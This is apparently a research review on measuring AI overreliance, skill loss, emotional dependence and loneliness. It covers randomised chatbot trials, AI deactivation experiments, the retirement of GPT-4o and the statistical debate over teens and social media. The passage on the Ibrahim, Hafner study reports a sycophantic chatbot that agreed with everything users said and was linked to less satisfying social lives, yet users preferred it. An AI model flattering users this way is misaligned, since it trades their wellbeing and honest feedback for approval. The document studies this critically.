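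Checking can also lower a person's accuracy when the AI is very accurate. Suppose Ben uses a system that is right on 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and he still accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. He gets 891 + 7 = 898 questions right, while Ana gets 990 by accepting everything. With these error rates, Ben's checking improves his accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than one time in eight. Models are now often more accurate than the people using them, so a user with an overreliance rate of 100% may be making the best decisions they can. A company should therefore report the final accuracy of people using the AI alongside that of people working alone and of the AI alone.

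Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, though. If one of the AI's ten errors is a fatal drug dose, and each right answer Ben rejects causes only a minute's delay, his caution may be justified.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more important as models improve, because the errors become harder to detect. They are probably right that people will catch a smaller share of the errors, but the total number accepted may still fall. If a system is wrong 20% of the time and a user accepts 30% of its errors, the user accepts six wrong answers in every 100. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the user accepts fewer than one in every 100, even if they now accept 90% of its errors.

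These experiments also take place in artificial settings. A programmer who will be blamed for a bug may check code more carefully than a paid volunteer, but one with 40 other tasks that day may check it less carefully.

People can also reasonably give up some skills. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more that language models could weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning, which people need to judge the AI's answers. This is a good reason to test broad abilities, which the studies of fractions, Trio and colonoscopies did not do.

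*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. This shows that many of them want to keep those skills, but not that they are losing them. Researchers could ask participants at the start of a study which skills they want to keep, and count a decline in a skill as harm to a participant's own aims only if they wanted to keep that skill. A hospital may still require its doctors to keep some skills they would happily give up.

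### Tasks without a single right answer

The error rates work best when the AI gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people rarely use chatbots this way. A user may ask for a business plan, keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and return with more questions, and the AI's first suggestion may influence everything that follows. They propose tracking how much of the AI's text users adopt at each stage and whether users check its sources. Measuring adoption has the same weakness as the acceptance rate, because keeping 90% of a good plan is not overreliance. Researchers would also have to judge each part of the plan, for example by counting how many of its false claims about the market the user kept.

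For advice about careers or relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest counting people as overreliant if they follow the AI's advice and do not achieve what they wanted. This avoids having to decide what the right advice was, but it does not separate bad advice from bad luck. Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare sensibly for a job interview may still lose the job to a better candidate. Comparing two randomly assigned groups would help, because luck should be about equal in both.

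Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance from overdependence. They see overreliance as a failure of judgment in a particular instance, and overdependence as a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. They concede there is little evidence of widespread harm from overreliance, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid measures. That explanation is plausible, but better measures might equally show that the harm is small.

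### Tests before and after release

Before release, a company could randomly assign people to do realistic tasks alone, with its current model or with the new one. It would plant errors of the kinds the new model makes, using a low error rate for some participants and a higher one for others. Afterwards, it would tell everyone which answers were wrong. It could report the error rates and final accuracy for each model. To measure learning, it would give participants something new to learn and test them without AI, immediately and again several weeks later.

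A study that scores overreliance this way would have to make sure that the unaided group didn't use AI. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's Trio study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check whether participants complied.

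Loss of skill takes longer to appear, so a company would have to look for it after release. Fan proposes asking users for permission to link their usage records to tests of what they can do alone. The company could test volunteers when they start using the product and again after six months, on the skills they use it for. It could also randomly assign some volunteers to a version that gives hints by default, and compare their unaided scores with those of people who get direct answers. These tests would not measure how giving up AI affects people's social lives, but each would take only about an hour.

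The groups would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A company would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, and about 1,600 for a difference of 0.1, or more if many people dropped out.

Employers are better placed to run some of these checks. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately audit doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice without it. A software firm could do the same by having programmers review some code without AI each month, including code with known bugs. If they began to miss more of these bugs, the firm could schedule more practice before the next AI outage.

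## Finding out what AI use does to people

Researchers can find out whether someone has lost a skill by giving them a task without AI, but there is no equivalent test for whether a chatbot has made them lonelier. Studies often compare heavy users with light ones, and the heavy users tend to be lonelier. The chatbot may take up time they would have spent with friends, but lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, and a divorce can make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

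Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely before a new chatbot appears. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others become heavy users, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%). Even if the chatbot cured the loneliness of 20 heavy users, 44% of heavy users would still be lonely, and a survey comparing them with light users would make a helpful product look harmful.

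Surveying the same people repeatedly helps because it can show whether loneliness came before the AI use, in which case the use did not cause it. But someone whose marriage is failing may start using a chatbot in March and become lonelier in April because of the marriage. To rule this out, researchers need a difference in AI use that the users did not choose.

| Design | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
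|---|---|---|
| Assign people different kinds of AI | The effect of one kind compared with another | Says nothing about having AI at all, unless one group goes without |
| Take AI away from existing users | The effect of a break on people willing to take one | The most dependent users may refuse |
| Study a sudden product change | How real users react, including very attached ones | Hard to know what would have happened without the change |

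### Assigning a kind of AI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked Americans to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). The final analysis covered 981 people.

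Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. The emotional dependence scale covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The researchers measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose Turkish version fitted a single factor badly. A dash in the table means they reported no significant difference.

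| Outcome | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open topics | More daily use (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5) | – | – | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

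These differences are all small. Even the largest, the lower emotional dependence with an engaging voice, is about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

The analysis also weakens the benefit of randomisation. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average and people with text for 4.4, and the researchers adjusted for this by comparing people who spent equal time. Text may look worse partly because this matches typical voice users, at about six minutes a day, with text users who are keener than most. The researchers also took their starting measurements of dependence and problematic use after the first week, so their analysis would miss any effect that appeared within days and then stayed level.

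The last column of the table received the most attention, since it links heavier use with worse results on all four outcomes. However, participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the five-minute minimum set by Fang and colleagues, so something else could have caused both the heavier use and the worse results. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for some of the difference between heavy and light users, but not for later events such as a breakup in week two. "Heavy" is also relative here, because the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was 28. To study heavy use, researchers could randomly ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

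The trial also had no group that went without AI. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and the researchers acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain the drop.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its users. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour by a chosen amount, to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults for conversations every weekday for four weeks.

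The warmer versions were initially more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank to four points by the twentieth session. People who had used them agreed more strongly, by six points on average, that they felt sad when the week's conversations were over, and were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Both effects were strongest for the moderately warm version, so making a chatbot slightly less effusive would not necessarily make it safer.

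Kirk and colleagues say that people who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed signs of dependency. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, but many people would fit it by chance because ratings drift up and down. The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The pattern still isn't AI dependence as this report defines it, because it doesn't require impairment. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the confidence interval excludes an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

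The researchers also let people say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took a little extra time, and 44% did so. After a month of use, people were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had used the AI once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people may say goodbye out of politeness. Very cold versions received many goodbyes, so there was no significant difference between warm and cold versions overall.

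A chatbot can also ingratiate itself by agreeing with everything its users say. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to have no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people. They also did not feel significantly less understood by others, which was one of the study's main outcomes.

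The experiment doesn't establish whether the agreeable AI made people's social lives less satisfying, as the title suggests, or the neutral chatbot made them more satisfying, perhaps by helping people see a friend's point of view. The group without a chatbot could have settled this, but it answered surveys only at the beginning and end, while the researchers measured social satisfaction weekly. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people who tried all three styles chose to continue with the agreeable one. A company that tests new models by asking which one users prefer could therefore choose the one that does their relationships the least good.

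### Taking AI away

A deactivation experiment comes closer to measuring what AI use as a whole does to people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. They could not detect use of other companies' phone apps.

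Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The reported *p*-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The 14-day group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

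According to the abstract, people also spent significantly more time socialising, but the average increase was not significant (*p* = 0.077). The gap between the groups did grow significantly over the two weeks, which would make sense if people needed time to change their habits.

Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI replaces small everyday exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described going back to these exchanges, but only 7.7% of written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked an AI. About as many answers reported little or no change in social life (42.3%) as an improvement (41.5%).

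Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group still reported less loneliness than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations, and much less time spent on AI, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in time spent or messages sent. People who have just been paid to give up AI may want to believe, or want the researchers to believe, that they now use it less. If they understated their use, they may also have understated their loneliness, which can't be checked against usage records.

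The records don't prove that people misreported their use, though. The published *p*-value implies a 95% interval of about −1.0 to +0.8 for the difference in logged time. If both results are in the same units, this range easily includes the fall that people reported. The records also covered fewer people and only ChatGPT. A larger sample of logs could show whether people changed their habits.

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who can't get through a day without a chatbot would probably have refused. So the experiment estimates the effect of a break on people who can take one fairly easily. The effect on more dependent people could be larger, because they have more to regain, or it could be harmful if AI is their main source of support. To find out, researchers could ask people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for a week, then offer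 the full amount to a random sample of those who asked for more than $40. The researchers would need to support anyone who struggled with the break.

A deactivation experiment also takes AI away from one person while everyone around them keeps it. A participant who goes back to asking colleagues for help is asking people who still use AI and can answer quickly. If a whole office gave up AI, its workers might talk more, or they might be too busy to help each other.

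### When a product suddenly changes

When companies take away something users love without asking them, researchers can learn about people who would never volunteer to give up a companion. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT.

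Many users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts about this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% of those on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "suicide". De Freitas cautions that the words in these posts are not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users.

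The share of negative posts can also change because different people are posting. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, 130 of them negative. After the update, the same people write another 870 contented posts, but there are about 530 complaints, many from people who had never posted before. The negative share rises from 13% to 38%, although none of the contented posters have changed their minds. To measure changes in people's views, researchers should follow the same users before and after the update.

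Researchers also need a comparison group, since mood on a forum may change for other reasons. If negative posts by Replika users rise by 25 percentage points while those by similar users of another companion app rise by five, the update probably accounts for 20 of those points. This method is called difference-in-differences. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined it with matching, which pairs people who start to use companions with similar people who do not. It found mixed effects, including more expressions of grief and more writing about other people. Matching can only account for differences that show in people's posts, and someone may start using a companion because of a loss they haven't written about.

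The campaign to bring back GPT-4o produced more evidence of distress. Huiqian Lai's analysis of 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o movement, covered in The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, found that users mourned the model much as people mourn a friend. The hashtag attracts people who want to keep the model, so these posts can show what the loss felt like but not how many users felt it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that Japanese-speaking and English-speaking users reacted very differently in the first 48 hours. Some groups quickly expressed loss, while others responded more with protest, irony or humour. A company that counted only posts about grief would therefore get a different rate in each language, even if equal shares of users were upset.

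OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and later scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026. It could have learned much more by retiring the model in stages and randomly choosing which users lost it first, because it could then have compared them with users who still had it. *The GPT-4o Shock* recommends gradual rollouts and a period when both models are available, to make the change easier for attached users.

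### Withdrawal, grief and inconvenience

Distress after such a change does not establish dependence. A user who writes "I can't cope without 4o" may be suffering from withdrawal, which means feeling bad after stopping something they did regularly. They may also be grieving for a particular companion, or annoyed that the new model is worse at editing their novel.

Some complaints about GPT-4o's successors may have been accurate. Users called the new models "cold" and "robotic", and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports no known earlier study that had measured these claims. If someone used GPT-4o to rehearse difficult conversations and the new model was bad at this, their distress would partly be a reasonable complaint about a product.

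Grief may also depend on how a company handles the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) notes that users report grief comparable to losing a person, and that no platform has designed an ending for these relationships. A company could cause less grief by giving users time to say goodbye, even if they were just as dependent beforehand. De Freitas told Boles that the risk of attachment to an AI is that it leaves people vulnerable to what the company does.

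Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, warn that when a robot stops responding, distress at losing a partner looks the same as irritation at a broken tool. To tell the two apart, they suggest offering people a matched alternative. After Sony stopped supporting its robot dog AIBO in 2014, some owners paid other companies to repair their own dog rather than buy a newer model. This suggests they were attached to that particular dog, because someone who only wanted a robot dog would probably have upgraded.

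Researchers could use the same idea to separate the causes of distress among people who use a companion chatbot for both company and practical help. They would randomly assign these people to the conditions below. The table gives the distress expected from each cause.

| Condition | Inconvenience | Withdrawal | Grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Low | Low | Low |
| The companion still chats but no longer helps with practical tasks | High | Low | Low |
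| An equally capable chatbot replaces the companion for good | Low | Low | High |
| No chatbots for two weeks, with a human assistant for practical tasks | Low | High | Low |

People in the last condition have no reason to grieve because they know their companion will return, but they may still miss it. To distinguish missing a companion from withdrawal, the study should include people who use chatbots heavily without a bond, such as those who constantly ask questions. If these users also feel restless and keep wanting to log on while somebody else does their tasks, withdrawal becomes a more likely explanation.

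To test what people are attached to in a robot, Khan and Blagrove propose offering them the original and an identical copy, each with and without the original's memory of them. If someone is equally happy with the copy as long as it has that memory, they value the shared history more than the particular machine. This is harder to test with a chatbot, because two copies of a model with the same memory behave identically, so the only difference would be what the company told the user.

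That makes the timing of an announcement useful. A company could tell a random half of users about a model's retirement two weeks ahead, and the rest one week ahead. If the first half became upset during the week when only they knew, the new model's faults could not be the reason, because nobody had used it yet. Permanently deleting a person's companion just for an experiment would be wrong, but companies could study the retirements they have already planned.

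The deactivation experiment provides some evidence that withdrawal from AI does not commonly make people miserable, since the 14-day group did not feel worse on average. But the entry rule probably excluded the people most likely to experience withdrawal, and a few bad days at the start might not show up in a two-week average. Participants reported their emotional state almost daily, so researchers could check for an early dip.

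They could also look at who broke the rules. Of the 263 people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 49 had not fully complied, although they would have been paid $80 for complying. Some may have had a deadline at work. Others may have meant to stop and been unable to, which would be better evidence of poor control than sadness about a retired model.

### Dropout and guessing the aim

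Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, or 39%. They excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. If people with plenty of friends got bored with the neutral voice and stopped using it, those left in that group would look lonelier, even if the voice had no effect on loneliness. The four-week study by Kirk and colleagues kept about 90% of its participants, so this is much less of a worry there.

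In the deactivation experiment, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. People in the one-day group had only $5.71 at stake for abstaining, so they had less reason to stay. By a rough calculation, the true effect on loneliness would be zero if the people who left the one-day group ended up 0.39 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and those who left the 14-day group were no different from those who stayed. That is a large difference, and the result held up when Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts. But neither the calculation nor the reweighting can rule out differences that the study did not measure.

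Participants may also guess what researchers hope to find. They know they are giving up ChatGPT for two weeks, and most people have heard that screens make us lonely. Having the comparison group abstain for one day makes the two groups' experiences more similar, but participants still know which group had the harder task. But participants did not report feeling happier, which they presumably would also have done if they wanted to please the researchers.

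Studies that assign different versions of a chatbot have less of this problem, because participants don't know what the other versions are like. In deactivation experiments, researchers could ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about and check whether the effect is larger among those who guessed correctly. They could also ask a friend of each participant how often the two had met.

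### Short trials and small groups

None of these experiments lasted longer than four weeks, apart from follow-up surveys. People found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank by more than half over 20 sessions, partly because people came to find the cold ones more engaging. A one-day trial would therefore have exaggerated the gap, and a four-week trial may be a similarly poor guide to the effects of a year's use. A four-week trial also could not detect a condition that, like gaming disorder, is normally diagnosed only after twelve months of symptoms. Companies could run longer trials cheaply by keeping a random 1% of users on an older or less warm version for a year, with their permission, and surveying them every few months.

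Average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial of only the vulnerable 2% would need about 16 in each group. Researchers don't know who those people are, but they could recruit people who have already tried and failed to cut down their use.

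The evidence about who is most affected is inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues found that a break reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. The daily-use result is surprising if heavy use makes people lonely, but participants estimated their own daily use and may have been wrong. The result for longer-term users may reflect the kind of person who signed up early, since people chose when to start using ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that agreeable AI had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI.

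These null results are also weak evidence that everyone reacts alike. Estimating the difference in effect between two halves of a sample requires about four times as many people as estimating the overall effect with the same precision, so most trials can detect only very large differences between subgroups. And the more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

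One result from the MIT and OpenAI trial is worth replicating. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender, rather than their own, ended the month 0.17 points lonelier on the four-point scale and more dependent on the chatbot. The difference in loneliness is about four times the largest difference between voice and text. The researchers treated the result as exploratory, but they had assigned the voices at random, so it is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a link with personality or past use. Another team could test it by assigning only the voice and naming loneliness as the main outcome in advance.

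## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Researchers who don't name a main outcome in advance can choose one after seeing which gives the most interesting result. They can also choose which people to include, which questions to add up and what to adjust for. These choices matter so much that researchers studying teenagers and screens have drawn opposite conclusions from the same surveys.

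One of these surveys, the Millennium Cohort Study, asked British 14-year-olds about their mood and their hours on social media. *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites an analysis of 10,904 of them by Kelly and colleagues, which found that those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data from the same study and two American surveys. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about their results was titled *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing*.

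Both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers are heavy users. Of these, 200 (20%) are depressed, compared with 900 (10%) of the other 9,000. Heavy users have twice the risk, but heavy use explains only 0.9% of the variance in depression, because 900 of the 1,100 depressed teenagers are not heavy users and most heavy users are not depressed. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that researchers who report only correlations can miss a risk that is concentrated in heavy users.

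### Running every defensible analysis

Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, a method developed by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson. A specification is one combination of analytical choices. Instead of picking one, researchers report the results of all the specifications they could defend:

1. They list the reasonable options for each choice, such as which questions measure well-being and whether to adjust for family income.
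2. They run every combination, or a sample if there are too many.
3. They plot the estimates from lowest to highest, which gives the curve. Marks underneath show the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see which ones push the result up or down.
4. They test the whole set. They create datasets in which the link is known to be zero, repeat all the analyses on each, and count how often the results are as strong as the real ones.

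Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a study claiming that hurricanes with female names cause more deaths because people take them less seriously. They ran 1,728 reasonable specifications. Most gave an effect in the same direction as the original result, but few were statistically significant, and the results as a whole were compatible with chance.

*Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, shows how quickly combinations of analysis choices multiply. One American survey had five questions on mental health. A researcher could use any one of them or average any combination, which gives 31 measures of well-being. With two ways to score the answers, three measures of technology use, and a choice of whether to include control variables, there were 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 specifications.

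| Survey | Teenagers | Possible specifications | Median association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 74,814 | 372 | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | 40,966 | −0.005 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | 603,979,752 | −0.032 |

For the British study, Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of the 604 million possible analyses. An association of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.035 standard deviations lower on well-being. In each survey, none of 500 datasets constructed to have no link gave a median association as strong as the real one, so the links are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are tiny and do not show that technology causes unhappiness.

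The 0.4% in the headline is the median share of variance that technology use explained in the British study. The medians for the two American surveys were lower, which is why the 0.4% is given as "at most". Some specifications exceeded it, and the median was 0.9% among British specifications that used only hours of social media.

Orben and Przybylski also compared technology use with other parts of teenagers' lives. In the British study, wearing glasses was linked to low well-being 1.45 times as strongly as technology use was. In the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, the link was 0.86 times as strong for eating potatoes and 4.3 times as strong for being bullied. Journalists remembered the potato comparison, but the British data could also have produced an alarming headline, because the link was only 1.02 times as strong for binge drinking as for technology use, and 1.14 times as strong for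 marijuana. In *Discussion*, the last chapter of her thesis, Orben mentions the marijuana result and concedes that there is no agreed way to decide which effects are large enough to matter.

### What pooling can hide

In *Underestimating digital media harm*, Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied that the analysis had hidden a larger link. Haidt (2023) writes in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* that they identified six choices, "each one defensible", that together made the link look smaller. One choice was to combine social media with television and other screen use, and another was to combine girls with boys. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020), a commentary on another paper by Orben and Przybylski, added that a simple correlation assumes a straight-line link and can obscure a curved one.

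Twenge, Haidt and two other researchers later reran the specification curves. They reproduced the original results when they made the same analysis choices. They then analysed social media separately from other screen use and girls separately from boys, gave each well-being scale equal weight, and left out controls that might be part of how social media does harm. The median associations for girls and social media then ranged from −0.11 to −0.24.

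The hardest choice is which variables to control for. Suppose a girl who spends every evening on Instagram grows apart from her parents and becomes unhappy as a result. Adjusting for closeness to parents would hide part of the harm researchers are looking for. But if she was never close to her parents and turned to Instagram for company, researchers who didn't adjust would blame Instagram for a family problem. In the British data, the median association was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. Orben accepts that researchers can disagree about controls such as closeness to parents, and she reports the results both ways.

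In their published reply, Orben and Przybylski compared technology use with listening to music in Monitoring the Future. Music had a median association of −0.182 with well-being in the thesis analysis, about as strong as the link Twenge and her co-authors found between social media and well-being for girls. Unhappy teenagers may simply listen to more music, so this association doesn't show that music makes them unhappy. When Orben followed teenagers over several years, a rise in a person's social media use predicted only slightly lower life satisfaction a year later (−0.05). However, more of the specifications were significant for girls than for boys, which is some support for analysing the sexes separately.

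The two sides' estimates are closer than their headlines suggest. Haidt points out that Orben's review of earlier research put the association between social media use and well-being at −0.10 to −0.15, and he puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at 0.15 to 0.20. They mainly disagree about whose well-being and which kind of screen use to study, and about how large an association would justify action.

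A specification curve cannot settle this, because its median depends on which specifications researchers include. The median association was about zero in the half of the 20,004 British specifications that used parents' ratings of their children, and −0.046 in the half that used the teenagers' own answers. If Orben and Przybylski had included fewer specifications based on parents' ratings, the overall median would have been more negative with the same data.

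Specifications can also share an error. In simulations, *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) shows that models which ignore other influences on mental health can produce biased conclusions. Running thousands of models will not remove the bias if none of them adjusts for bullying. Haidt argues that a girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may become lonelier, even if they would all be happier without it. Comparing individual users with non-users would miss this group effect, whatever the specification.

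More recent reviews still reach different conclusions. Haidt and Rausch discuss a review of 226 studies by Hancock and colleagues, which found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with a combined measure of well-being, but 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, report only a very weak link with anxiety and depression across 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24. PsyPost's *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* describes a review that linked social media to poorer mental health, based on 153 studies that followed children aged two to 19 over time. The last two reviews may differ partly because they covered different people.

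*A collective review on some potential negative impacts* is the largest attempt at agreement. More than 120 researchers judged 26 common claims through a Delphi process, which collects expert opinions in structured rounds. A large majority agreed that heavy smartphone and social media use can cause sleep problems, and that it correlates with attention problems and behavioural addiction. They judged the evidence for most of the other claims insufficient. An earlier version, by Capraro, Globig and colleagues, was more confidently titled *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts*.

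AI research could easily repeat this dispute, with companies averaging over all uses and users while critics examine one subgroup after another. Both should say which group they are most worried about, and why, before looking at the data.

### 108 ways to count dependent users

Researchers' flexibility begins with how they measure a construct. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about whether a measure is valid, and therefore about a study's conclusions. These decisions need not be dishonest, but often researchers do not report them, so nobody can judge them. Flake and Fried want researchers to state what construct they mean, why they chose a measure, how they scored it, and whether they changed it or invented it for the study.

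Orben found many such choices in papers based on Monitoring the Future. Researchers had picked different questions from the same scales to measure depression or self-esteem, which made the established questionnaires "more of an accessory for publication than a guide for analysis". An influential paper by Twenge and colleagues combined questions from the depression and self-esteem scales in a new way. For social media, only about 12% of the alternative combinations gave a more negative result. This does not prove that Twenge and colleagues chose the combination because of its result, but readers could not have known how unusual the result was.

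A company that searches its chats for signs of dependence has similar choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Definition | Attachment, emotional dependence or any AI dependence |
| Threshold | Mild, moderate or severe signs |
| Time window | A week or a year |
| Population | All users, or only those active on at least ten days a month |
| Classifier | Three versions of the software |

These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 possible headline figures. Suppose the broadest definition gives three times the rate of the narrowest, the lowest threshold six times the rate of the highest, and a one-year window four times the rate of a one-week window. Suppose also that counting only frequent users raises the rate by half, and that the most lenient classifier flags twice as many people as the strictest. If these effects multiply, the highest figure will be 216 times the lowest. Without inventing any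 data, the company could report that 0.02% of its users show signs of dependence, or that 4.3% do.

OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% is one such figure. Because OpenAI has not published its rubric, outsiders cannot tell where the estimate would fall among the alternatives. They can at least apply the rubrics of Sharma and colleagues to other conversations.

A company could run all 108 versions and publish the range, much as Orben and Przybylski did. This would be most useful for showing which choices matter. If the classifier makes little difference but the threshold changes the rate sixfold, the company should spend its time on interviews to find out which threshold corresponds to impairment. It should not report only the median of the 108, because the median would change if someone added a fourth classifier.

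### Twenty outcomes

Researchers who test many outcomes will probably find something even if nothing is there. At the usual 5% level, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a company compares two equally safe models on 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. On average, one of the 20 comparisons will be significant. If the company reports only that one, readers will think the models differ.

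Outcomes in studies of dependence are usually related. For example, someone who feels lonely is also more likely to report problematic use. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of getting at least one is lower than the 64% expected if the 20 outcomes were independent. If all 20 always moved together, the chance would be 5%.

The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI made five comparisons for each of four outcomes, or 20 tests in all, and at least 13 were significant. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the results as a whole, although it could explain a few of them.

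The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.25%, which brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a particular harm at the 5% threshold would have only a 41% chance at 0.25%.

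Fixing the analysis in advance matters because a company usually wants to find no harm, whereas an academic often wants to find an effect. A company could add 19 unimportant outcomes to a study, correct for testing all 20 and report that it found no significant effects. It would be better to choose one or two main outcomes beforehand, such as failed attempts to cut down combined with trouble at work or home, and treat the rest as exploratory.

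### Publishing the plan first

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before seeing the results. It lets readers check whether the reported outcome is the one the researchers originally chose. Some of the most important AI experiments have already been preregistered, including the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues and the MIT and OpenAI trial.

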